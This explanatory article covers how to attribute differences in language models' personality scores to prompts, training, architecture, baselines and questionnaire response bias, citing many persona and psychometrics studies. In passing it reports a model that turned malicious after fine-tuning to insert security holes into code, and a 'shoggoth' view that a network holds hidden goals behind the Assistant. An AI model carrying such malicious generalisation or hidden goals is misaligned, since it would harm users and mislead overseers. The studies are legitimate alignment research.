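# Separating persona effects from training-data and architecture effects when comparing language models' personalities

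## What can make two models score differently on personality

Language models score differently on the personality tests that psychologists use on people, even when researchers ask every model to play the same character. These differences can have several unrelated causes, some in the instruction, some in how the developer built and trained the model, and some in the test.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested chat models by having them answer as a very agreeable person, described with a list of adjectives such as "extremely trustful", "extremely honest" and "extremely kind". Each model rated how well 300 statements described it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated this with 50 different snippets of biography added to the persona. The median agreeableness score was 3.27 for Mistral 7B Instruct (a small open model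 from the French company Mistral AI), 3.89 for Meta's Llama 2-Chat 7B, and 4.66 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first two models are about the same size ("7B" means roughly seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets). They got the same persona and statements, but their scores differed by 0.62 points.

These models differ mainly in responsiveness, meaning how far a model's score moves when someone gives it a persona. The Mistral model had the lowest agreeableness score of the three with the agreeable persona, but the highest with the opposite persona (extremely distrustful, extremely dishonest and so on), at 2.33 against 1.80 for the Llama model and 1.07 for GPT-4o. Between the two extremes, the median moved 0.94 points for Mistral, 2.09 for Llama and 3.59 for GPT-4o. These figures don't explain why the Mistral model responded less, and understanding the possible causes requires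 knowing how a chat model is made.

### How a chat model comes about

Ye, Jin and colleagues' review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics* (2025), describes two phases of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of books, articles and web pages. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training), and reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely.

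Pretraining and post-training can both affect personality scores. A model's training prior is the tendency it has from its training data before anyone requests a persona. A post-trained model also has a default persona, the assistant character it shows when nobody has asked for a different one.

Architecture is the design of the network. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate each word to the words before it. State-space models, which are rarer, instead carry forward a compressed summary of the text so far. Whoever deploys a finished model can also start every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually don't see.

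### Three ways to give a model a persona

Persona induction means making a model express a chosen character, and the easiest way to do it is with a prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues began their prompts with "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description", then gave a biography and personality adjectives. They set the strength of each trait with the qualifiers "a bit", "very" and "extremely", which yielded nine levels per trait.

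Fine-tuning puts the persona into the model's parameters instead. The researcher trains the model further on examples of the character's speech, often adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The model then adopts the persona without being instructed to.

Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the parameters alone and changes the numbers that the network computes while it runs. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, describe a common recipe. Run the model on texts that show the trait and on texts that show its opposite, record the internal state at some layer of the network in both cases, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction $v$. During generation, add it to the internal state $h$ at that layer:

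$$\tilde{h} = h + \beta \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how hard to push. Dividing by the length of $v$ means that only its direction counts.

The method used to induce a persona affects what a difference in scores can be attributed to. A prompt works only as well as the model follows instructions, a skill that comes largely from post-training, so the persona effect measured in a prompting study partly reflects post-training. Steering depends less on that skill, but the researcher has to compute a new steering vector $v$ for each model, so the two models don't receive quite the same treatment.

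### What the score is a score of

Most of this work uses the Big Five, psychology's standard set of broad traits: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Each divides into narrower facets. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) lists trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy among the facets of agreeableness, and notes that psychologists also link the trait to avoiding conflict and giving way on one's own positions. In a language model, a trait is a regular pattern in the output. Ye and colleagues explicitly make no claim about an inner psychological state behind it, and comparing two models doesn't require such a claim.

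A trait score is a number that shows how strongly a model displays a trait. Researchers measure it in three main ways, most commonly with questionnaires. The 300 statements above come from the IPIP-NEO, a public-domain inventory. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) is similar but has only 44 statements.

Scenario tests describe a situation and ask the model to choose what to do. The largest is probably TRAIT. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) reports that its 8,000 items combine established inventories with a database of everyday situations.

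The remaining option is to let the model write freely and then rate the text. The rater may be a person, a purpose-built classifier or, increasingly, a judge model, which is another language model with a scoring rubric.

Ye and colleagues report studies of values and political opinions in which a model's multiple-choice answers differed from what it wrote in free text. Serapio-García and colleagues found better agreement on personality. They had four large models answer a questionnaire and write social media posts under the same personas, then scored the posts with a classifier trained on real users' updates. Questionnaire and post scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in comparable human data. The comparison favors the models, though, because the same adjectives in the prompt influenced both of a model's scores.

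### Seven sources of a difference

1. The persona instruction. If two studies word the persona differently, the wording alone may account for the gap. Prompts also work better on some traits than on others. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), asking for a trait clearly raised openness and neuroticism above the unprompted level, but did less for agreeableness and conscientiousness, perhaps because assistants already score high on those two. In the Mistral and Llama case the wording was identical, so it can't explain the gap by itself. It can only do so together with something about the models.

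2. Pretraining data. Early models such as GPT-3 scored above human averages on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Ye and colleagues put this down to the unfiltered text that went into them.

3. Post-training. Newer models tend to come out high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, and the review credits this to training that favours safe and helpful answers. Post-training also affects whether a score means anything. Serapio-García and colleagues checked how well each model's IPIP-NEO scores matched its BFI scores, which should measure the same traits. For the base model Llama 2 7B the average correlation was −0.01. For the chat version of the same model it was 0.59.

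4. Architecture and size. Within the Llama 2-Chat family, the distance between the "extremely disagreeable" and "extremely agreeable" medians grew from 2.09 points at 7 billion parameters to 2.44 at 13 billion and 3.04 at 70 billion.

5. The training seed, which is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce somewhat different models. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) deals with this by training five seeds on each of two pretrained models and checking that the main findings hold in all ten. Few others do, and for a commercial model nobody outside the company can.

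6. Decoding settings and hidden prompts. A model outputs probabilities, and the user's software picks words from them. A high "temperature" makes the picks more varied; "greedy" decoding always takes the likeliest word. Serapio-García and colleagues kept this out of their questionnaire scores by comparing the probabilities of the five answer options directly. A system prompt that the provider adds is harder to exclude, because the researcher may not know that it exists.

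7. The test. Personality scores can shift when someone paraphrases the items, reorders them or puts a conversation in front of them, a caution that *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) takes from earlier work and applies to its own questionnaire. Models can also have a response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says.

The last of these bears directly on the opening case. Cronbach's alpha measures whether the items of a scale move together, with a value near 1 meaning that they do. With no trait persona in the prompt, Mistral 7B Instruct had an alpha of 0.31 for agreeableness, while the largest Llama 2-Chat model had 0.92. Agreeing with some agreeableness items raises the score and agreeing with others lowers it, so a model whose answers only loosely track the content will score near the middle of the scale under any persona. Mistral's medians of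 2.33 and 3.27 seem to fit this pattern, so some of its apparent resistance to being agreeable may be inconsistency in its answers.

### Why "the model" is not one cause

Many comparisons report scores by model name without separating the possible causes of the differences. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) profiles 22 released models and reports, for example, that GigaChat had the highest depression scores, GPT-6-Luna had no symptoms, and Qwen3 led on aggression and Machiavellianism. These results may be useful for describing what users will meet, but they don't explain why the models differ. GigaChat and GPT-6-Luna come from different companies with different data and post-training, and very likely differ in size, architecture and hidden prompts as well. The same study found nearly identical profiles for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but these models share a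 developer and may share any of these features, so the similarity doesn't show which one matters.

In a statistical analysis, the factor "model" combines many possible causes of score differences, including training data and architecture. A large model effect shows that at least one of these causes matters, but it is not enough to attribute the effect to training data or architecture specifically.

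Even comparisons that look well controlled often leave two or three possible causes that can't be separated. Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct come from the same company, but the distance between the two agreeableness extremes is 0.94 for Mistral and 2.24 for Mixtral. Mixtral is bigger, using 12.9 billion parameters for each word against Mistral's 7 billion. It is also a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network work on any given word. Serapio-García and colleagues concede in a footnote that Mixtral's better results may be partly due to its design as well as its size, and there's no way to tell from these two models alone how much each contributed.

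The same study also compares two instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM model, both with 62 billion parameters, one of which was pretrained on almost twice as much text. The distance on agreeableness was 3.05 for the ordinary version and 3.38 for the longer-trained one. Because the models are the same size, the amount of pretraining is a plausible cause. But each version was trained only once, so part of the 0.33 difference could come from the random seed, and on openness the ordinary version had the slightly larger distance (2.83 against 2.75).

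### Where the measurements come from, and the dispute over them

Much of the current practice goes back to a study first posted in 2023 and later extended to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the peer-reviewed version, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Earlier researchers had given questionnaires to language models, but mostly without checking whether the scores were valid measurements.

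To check whether personality measurements are reliable and valid for language models, Serapio-García and colleagues needed varied respondents. They simulated 1,250 per model by combining 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. They then tested whether items for the same trait moved together, whether the two personality inventories agreed, whether different traits stayed distinct, and whether scores related to other questionnaires as they do in people (agreeableness to low aggression, for instance). Base models failed nearly all of these tests. Larger instruction-tuned models did well, with Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o reaching an average correlation of 0.90 between the inventories. They concluded that the measurements are reliable and valid for some models under some prompts, and that prompts can shape the traits.

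Others have since disputed the claim of validity. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) attributes most of the variation between 56 models to response bias. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reports that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores on a Big Five inventory given to 244 models.

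The two sides were partly measuring different things. Serapio-García and colleagues looked at how one model's scores vary across prompts, while the critics' figures concern how scores vary between models. A questionnaire could be quite good at detecting that a model has switched from a kind persona to a cruel one, but poor at ranking that model against another. Anyone asking why Mistral scored 3.27 and Llama 3.89 is using the questionnaire to compare models, which is the use with the weakest evidence.

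## Choosing the contrast and the baseline

A researcher comparing how readily two models take on a persona has to choose how to express the change in score and what baseline to measure it from, and either choice can reverse the result.

### Four ways to express the change

Suppose a persona should raise agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 5. In this invented example, model A scores 3.0 without the persona and 4.5 with it, while model B scores 4.2 without it and 4.9 with it. Call the baseline score $s_0$ and the score under the persona $s_1$. A study could compare the models on any of these:

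1. The score under the persona, $s_1$.
2. The change from baseline, $s_1 - s_0$.
3. The change as a share of the room left on the scale, $(s_1 - s_0)/(5 - s_0)$. For a persona that should lower the score, the room left is $s_0 - 1$.
4. The change in log odds. Rescale each score to run from 0 to 1, using $p = (s - 1)/4$, and then compute

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Larger |
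|---|---|---|---|
| Score under the persona | 4.5 | 4.9 | B |
| Change from baseline | 1.5 | 0.7 | A |
| Share of room left | 0.75 | 0.875 | B |
| Change in log odds | 1.95 | 2.28 | B |

Model A moves more than twice as far as Model B in raw points, but B covers a larger share of the change available to it and moves further in log odds. Which model is "more responsive" therefore depends on the scale, so calling one more responsive means little without specifying the scale.

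A developer can use the score under the persona to see which model will seem kinder to users, but that score mixes the persona's effect with the model's starting point. The raw change is easy to read, but it puts a model that starts high at a disadvantage. B, for example, could not have gained more than 0.8 points. This matters in practice because assistants tend to start high on agreeableness. The share of room left corrects for that but becomes erratic near the top, where a model uses all of its room by rising just a tenth of a point, from 4.9 to 5.0. Log odds also stretch the ends of the scale. A move from 4.90 to 4.95 counts for as much as a move from 3.0 to about 3.7, and a score of exactly 5 gives an infinite value.

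Log odds make more sense when the model chooses between two answers, because its output is then a pair of probabilities. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measure persona effects this way. They ask the same question under two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as high or low tolerance for risk, and subtract the log odds of answer A under one prompt from the log odds under the other. Even then, the sizes of the effects may not be comparable between models. Halving a model's temperature doubles all its log odds, and so doubles every persona effect, without changing which attributes affect its answers. A model whose probabilities are generally more extreme will look more responsive for the same reason. A more responsive model also isn't necessarily more realistic. In the paper's comparison with human surveys, the more responsive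 of two checkpoints sometimes matched people's answers less closely.

A fifth measure, the change divided by the baseline score, is best avoided for questionnaires because it depends on how the scale is numbered. It gives A a rise of 50% and B a rise of 17%, but relabelling the same scale to run from 0 to 4 changes these to 75% and 22%. Accuracy has a real zero, so the calculation is legitimate there, but it still exaggerates changes in weak models. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. On the reasoning benchmark BBH, the smallest model had a baseline accuracy of 11.7% and the largest 78.2%, so a loss of five percentage points would be a 43% fall for the smallest and a 6% fall for the largest.

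The safest practice is to choose the measure before seeing the results and to publish $s_0$ and $s_1$ for every model so that readers can calculate the other measures.

### Subtracting one change from the other

The usual way to compare two models' changes is a difference in differences:

$$D = (s_{A,1} - s_{A,0}) - (s_{B,1} - s_{B,0})$$

For the invented models, $D$ is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. The same subtraction gives −0.125 when each shift is measured as a share of the room left on the scale, and −0.33 when it is measured in log odds, so the sign of the difference depends on the measure. $D$ estimates how differently the two models respond to the persona but doesn't identify the cause.

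The subtraction removes anything that adds the same amount to a model's score in both conditions. If model B tends to agree with every statement and this raises its score by 0.3 with and without the persona, the 0.3 cancels. Reading $D$ as a difference in response to the persona requires four assumptions:

- A point means the same in both models and at every height on the scale. The A and B example shows how much hangs on this one.
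- Each model's response bias stays the same when the persona is present. A persona that makes a model answer more carefully, or more extremely, breaks this assumption.
- The baseline condition is equivalent in the two models.
- Any effect of simply adding text to the prompt is equal in the two models.

The last two often fail, for reasons that take up most of the rest of this section.

Both conditions should also use the same items and settings. Chen and colleagues call their version a within-item paired design. They ran every question in six benchmarks with identical input and deterministic decoding, once normally and once while steering neurons associated with a Big Five trait. This pairing removes differences between questions and most of the random variation in output.

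Comparing a steered model with the unsteered one, as this study did, can't show that the *trait* caused the change. The researchers tested ten personas, one high and one low on each of the five traits. Averaged over four models of similar size, all ten raised accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark by 10.9 to 15.1 points and lowered accuracy on BBH, a reasoning benchmark. Because reasoning got worse at both ends of every trait, some of the harm probably comes from disturbing the network at all. Steering unrelated neurons equally hard would have been a better baseline for separating that harm from the effect of the trait.

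### Six baselines

Every baseline removes some influences from the comparison and leaves others in. A study should use the same kind of measurement for its baseline and its persona score, since a model's self-report and an observer's rating can give different baselines.

**An empty system prompt** is the simplest baseline. It removes the influence of the researcher's wording but leaves in the model's default persona and any hidden instructions from the provider. The persona condition also has more text than this baseline, so the difference between them includes any effect of simply having more text.

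**A neutral assistant prompt**, such as "You are a helpful assistant", gives both models the same stated role and ensures that both conditions contain a system prompt. It does not remove the default persona and may strengthen it. Its exact wording can also matter. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) used a generic assistant prompt as the reference for ten models and ran a separate condition with no prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical choices on all 110 items, a fresh run of the same model under the same prompt scored 0.979, while unrelated models scored about 0.89. This gap is only about 0.09, so a study that never reruns its baseline could easily mistake noise for an effect.

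The same paper describes how Luz de Araujo and Roth had earlier accounted for the effects of wording. They gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". A persona effect then has to exceed the variation among the paraphrases. Overall, results did vary more across personas than across paraphrases.

**A base model with a text-completion frame** removes post-training, and with it the trained assistant character. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researcher has to write the questionnaire as a document the model can continue. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) ends its version with "My rating is", so that the most likely next word is a number. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents each item as plain text and compares the probabilities of the possible answers. It warns that the resulting scores aren't comparable in absolute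 terms with scores from post-trained models. The training prior and the frame still influence a base model's scores. The scores also may not measure the trait at all, as happened with Llama 2 7B.

**Opposite personas in pairs** require no neutral condition. The researcher induces high agreeableness, then low agreeableness, and subtracts one score from the other. The distances between the agreeableness extremes for Mistral, Llama and GPT-4o were contrasts of this kind. Subtracting removes the default persona's starting level and any effect that both persona prompts have equally, such as lengthening the input. Chen and colleagues calculate the same gap for steering, which isolates the trait's direction far better than a comparison with the unsteered model. Accuracy was on average 11.17 points higher with high openness than with low openness. For neuroticism, the average gap was −1.86 points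 and its direction was much less consistent.

The gap between two opposite personas doesn't show how far each one moved the model. A model that readily becomes cruel but hardly becomes any kinder may have the same gap as one that moves equally both ways. Ceiling effects still matter. The pair may also change more than the intended trait. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) finds that changing one attribute of a simulated user can also shift choices that depend on another attribute, if the prompt leaves that other attribute open. A disagreeable persona could also come out more neurotic, and a score for either trait would then reflect some of both.

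When the baseline is **the average over many personas**, each persona's effect is its difference from the model's mean score across the set. The result then depends on which personas are in the set, rather than on one default persona or one neutral wording. If most of the personas are villains, an ordinary office worker will show a large positive effect on agreeableness. Two models' averages are comparable only if both models played the same personas and played them recognisably.

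**A placebo persona** adds text that should have no bearing on the trait, ideally in the same place and at the same length as the real persona. Using it as the baseline removes the general effect of adding text, but the default persona remains, as does any unintended relevance of the placebo to the trait.

### Why a chat model has no persona-free condition

Four of these baselines may still have a persona, although they appear not to: the empty prompt, the neutral prompt, the placebo and the base model. For the first three, the best evidence of a persona comes from inside the network.

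Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, wanted to know where the default assistant character sits among all the characters that a model can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from *consultant* and *gamer* to *ghost* and *hive*, they wrote five system prompts and had the model answer 240 questions under each, which made 1,200 responses per role. A judge model discarded the responses that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the network's internal state over the remaining responses, which gave one vector per role. (A role could yield two vectors, since they kept full and partial role-play apart.)

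They measured the default persona on the same 240 questions, under four prompts such as "Respond as yourself" and once with no system prompt. They then looked for the directions along which the role vectors differed most. The main one ran from fantastical or theatrical characters (*bard*, *ghost*, *leviathan*) to professional ones (*evaluator*, *reviewer*, *consultant*), and it was nearly the same in all three models. The default assistant was 0.03 from the professional end of this direction, on a scale where the lowest and highest roles are 0 and 1. On the next nine directions it was in the middle.

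The Assistant Axis itself is a simple contrast, the mean internal state of the default assistant minus the mean of the fully played roles:

$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The condition that many studies call "no persona" lies at the edge of the range of personas, and its character differs somewhat between models. The traits closest to the default were calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and diplomatic and supportive for Llama. A prompt for a warm, patient character therefore requires a smaller change from Llama than from Gemma, and a difference in differences would make Llama look less responsive.

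The default assistant character can also survive a persona prompt. When the researchers told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When they subtracted some of the axis from its internal state while it ran, it answered the same prompt as an economist born in São Paulo. Steering away from the assistant end of the axis made all three models more likely to give up the assistant identity, and strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. A weak persona effect may mean that the assistant character is still partly present.

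The default can also shift during a conversation. In long simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. A baseline from the first turn of a questionnaire may not hold for the tenth turn of a therapy-like chat, so each persona condition needs a baseline from the same kind of conversation, at the same turn.

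This leaves the base model as a possible baseline. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the internal states of the corresponding base models. Since base models don't answer questions about themselves, the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions per opening at each steering strength, and another language model sorted these into categories.

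Steering the base models harder toward the assistant end produced more completions in the voice of therapists, consultants and other people in supportive jobs, and far fewer mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose. The self-descriptions contained more words for agreeableness, such as *friendly* and *kind*. Gemma's also became less extraverted and less neurotic, and Llama's became less open. So the direction that marks the assistant in a chat model already represented a type of helpful human in the base model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that directions for personality traits form early in pretraining, and that vectors from base checkpoints still steer the finished chat model.

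Subtracting the default persona as a baseline also subtracts part of the training prior, because post-training built that persona from characters learned in pretraining. A base model isn't a persona-free baseline either, because any text it continues has an implied author, and the prompt's framing helps determine who that author is.

### The persona selection model and its critics

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offer a general account of these findings and credit the basic idea to many earlier writers. They argue that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting the people who wrote it and the people in it, and that post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, most of what users see is the Assistant's behaviour.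 *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly describes the Assistant as a "privileged" persona among the many that remain available.

If this is right, the change from baseline measures the difference between two characters the same network can produce, rather than the effect of adding a character to a network that had none.

Much of the evidence for the account comes from models generalising in unexpected ways. A chat model fine-tuned to insert security holes into code can start talking about harming people. The explanation would be that a malicious character is the most likely to write such code, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered as if it were the nineteenth century.

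A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, the commenter argued, so a model that learned to write it and stayed friendly would also have seemed to confirm the theory. The commenter would have given more weight to surprising predictions made in advance. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples looked deliberate, and that no one could have claimed a null result with the bird names as support. The commenter agreed that the bird-name result was harder to explain away. The demand for advance predictions seems fair, and *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to meeting it. The researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, with no assistant in them, and the assistants took on traits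 from the characters they resembled.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant persona explains. Under what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters. Under the "shoggoth" view, the network has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant. The router view falls between these, with post-training adding a simple mechanism that picks a persona to suit the situation. A router would make it harder to choose a baseline, because the character that answers a questionnaire might not be the one that answers an angry customer.

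Removing the chat formatting from a chat model is not a reliable substitute for obtaining its base model, because the Assistant's preferences can still affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. The Assistant often seems to disappear without the formatting. For example, given "Please write me a poem about cats" as bare text, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as a fragment of a computer file. But in another experiment, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a *user's* message about a coin flip, where heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, it kept favouring the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

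Other critics think the account will fail for models with a great deal of reinforcement learning. In the debate under *I'm Bearish on Personas for ASI Safety*, a LessWrong post about superintelligent AI, one side argued that rewarding a model for reasoning better than any human writer will weaken the circuits that imitate humans and build new ones. The other side expected earlier character traits to persist, with new skills added around them. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the account became no less useful during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, but they did not measure this. The question is still open. If the critics are right, two chat models with very different amounts of reinforcement learning may have defaults of different kinds, which would undermine the assumption that their baselines are equivalent.

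### What irrelevant text does

The remaining assumption is that extra text affects both models equally. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Principled Personas*. They ran nine chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some prompts added a persona that should make no difference, either one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours. For each task, they compared the worst-performing of these personas with no persona.

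The irrelevant attributes often affected accuracy, lowering it by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. The effect varied widely between models. The colour sentences significantly changed the result on 14% of tasks for Qwen2.5 3B and on 59% for Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models were no more robust in general, and telling the models to disregard irrelevant attributes helped only the largest ones.

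These figures overstate the typical effect, because the lowest of twelve results will usually fall below the baseline by chance alone. But a separate regression, which didn't pick out the worst case, also found that irrelevant personas significantly lowered accuracy. The study measured correct answers rather than personality, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trait scores, but the risk does. If a sentence about the colour green can affect one model much more than another, a comparison against an empty prompt may attribute to the persona an effect that any sentence would have had.

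If, in the earlier example, a paragraph about ocean currents raises model A from 3.0 to 3.3 and leaves model B at 4.2, the persona's content accounts for only 1.2 points of A's 1.5-point increase. The difference in differences then falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

Babu and colleagues had each model write a description of itself, then gave that description to a fresh copy of the same model as its system prompt. If any persona should leave a model unchanged, this one should. Yet similarity to the model's own baseline fell from 0.979 to 0.918, only modestly further than it fell with placebo prompts, which were unrelated prose of about the same length on topics such as ocean currents.

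Other studies find placebo effects that are smaller relative to the persona's. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 act as a financial agent and repeated either its persona instructions or a legal notice of the same length at every step. The notice had a small but detectable effect (p = 0.041), and the persona instructions had an effect about ten times as large. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) replaced facts about a persona with neutral facts, for example about Antarctica. In Llama 3.3 70B, the neutral facts had a bit over a third of the persona facts' effect on the study's measure of belief. In another model they had no such effect, which is one more reason to run the placebo on every model in a comparison.

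The easiest mistake is to let prompt length differ between conditions. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) built a control for its simulated help-seekers by removing all the personality text and keeping age, job, income and other details identical to the byte. This cut the prompt from 6,243 characters to 1,723, so the contrast mixes the effect of personality with that of length. *PsyAgent* (2026) avoids this by using a profile that doesn't match the target person as its control, with an average of 514 tokens (words or parts of words) in both conditions. Accuracy in reproducing the target's personality was 72.2% with the right profile, 55.7% with the wrong one and 55.2% with none, which makes length an unlikely explanation for the gain. However, the wrong profile may contain cues that contradict the target, so it isn't strictly neutral.

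Names are also a risky baseline in personality research, because a model may associate *Gustavo* or *Yumi* with a gender or culture, and therefore with a temperament. Dull factual prose is safer, and it is better to average the scores from several versions so that the result doesn't depend on one paragraph.

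## Ruling out differences made by the test

A careful baseline and a placebo persona can't correct for differences that the questionnaire itself produces. One model may look more agreeable than another only because it tends to pick high numbers, and a persona may seem to raise a trait when it has only changed that tendency. Meyer and colleagues offer a way to separate the tendency from the trait in any questionnaire that contains reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait.

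### Separating a trait from a response bias

A neuroticism scale might contain the item "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool". An anxious respondent agrees about worrying and disagrees about keeping cool, while a respondent who simply favours high numbers agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

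Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ is the response bias (positive for a lean toward high numbers) and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for an ordinary, forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Over many items the noise mostly cancels, so the mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items come out close to

$$\bar R_f = \theta + b, \qquad \bar R_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

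The trait moves these means in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction. Half their difference therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f - \bar R_r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - m$$

Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, so $m = 3$, and averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference is 0.3, so the trait estimate is 3.3. Half the sum is 3.9, so the bias is 0.9. This model is close to neutral on the trait but strongly inclined to pick high numbers.

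With only the forward-keyed items, its score would have been 4.2. With only the reverse-keyed items, which researchers score by subtracting each answer from 6, it would have been 2.4. In general, if a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score is (apart from noise)

$$T = \theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

The bias drops out only when exactly half the items are reverse-keyed.

### How much of the variation between models is bias

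Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open (1 to 70 billion parameters) and 10 proprietary. They used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO, and 24 came from a set of questionnaires and gambling tasks on risk-taking. Each model saw each item in a new conversation and gave its most likely answer. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people on the IPIP-NEO and 1,507 on the risk instruments.

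Their main test is a correlation. For every respondent, take the mean answer to forward-keyed items and the mean answer to reverse-keyed items, then correlate the two across respondents. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar R_f, \bar R_r) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

It is negative when respondents differ mostly in the trait and positive when they differ mostly in bias. Across the Big Five, the correlation ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The share of systematic variation that comes from bias follows directly from the correlation $\rho$:

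$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

By this measure, response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations are still +0.55 to +0.74, which implies a share of about 78–87% for models.

Some models leaned toward high answers and others toward low ones, so the bias isn't simply eagerness to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes the same split on yes/no questions, with some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no". Larger open models had slightly less bias, but the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models' bias was closer to people's. It typically matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness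 and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

A bias toward high numbers also distorts Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a questionnaire's quality. It raises every answer on a forward-keyed scale, so the items correlate regardless of their content. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with how strongly the items moved together in models' answers, compared with −0.41 in people's. Alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. On balanced instruments, the items hardly moved together, and alpha even turned negative. A high alpha is therefore weak evidence of a coherent trait unless the scale is balanced.

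Choice tasks have the same problem. A model that tends to choose the option labeled "B" will appear risk-seeking if the risky gamble is always B. Reversing the order of the answer options for every item didn't remove the pattern. Meyer and colleagues haven't tried reversing it for only half the items, which might remove it.

### What the 81–90% leaves open

A high bias share doesn't mean that every model is very biased, because $\pi_b$ is a ratio. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 among both people and models, while the trait has a standard deviation of 0.8 among people but only 0.13 among models. The bias share is then 12% for people and 84% for models, although the bias is equally large in both. Models might differ little in their traits because developers have trained them toward much the same assistant.

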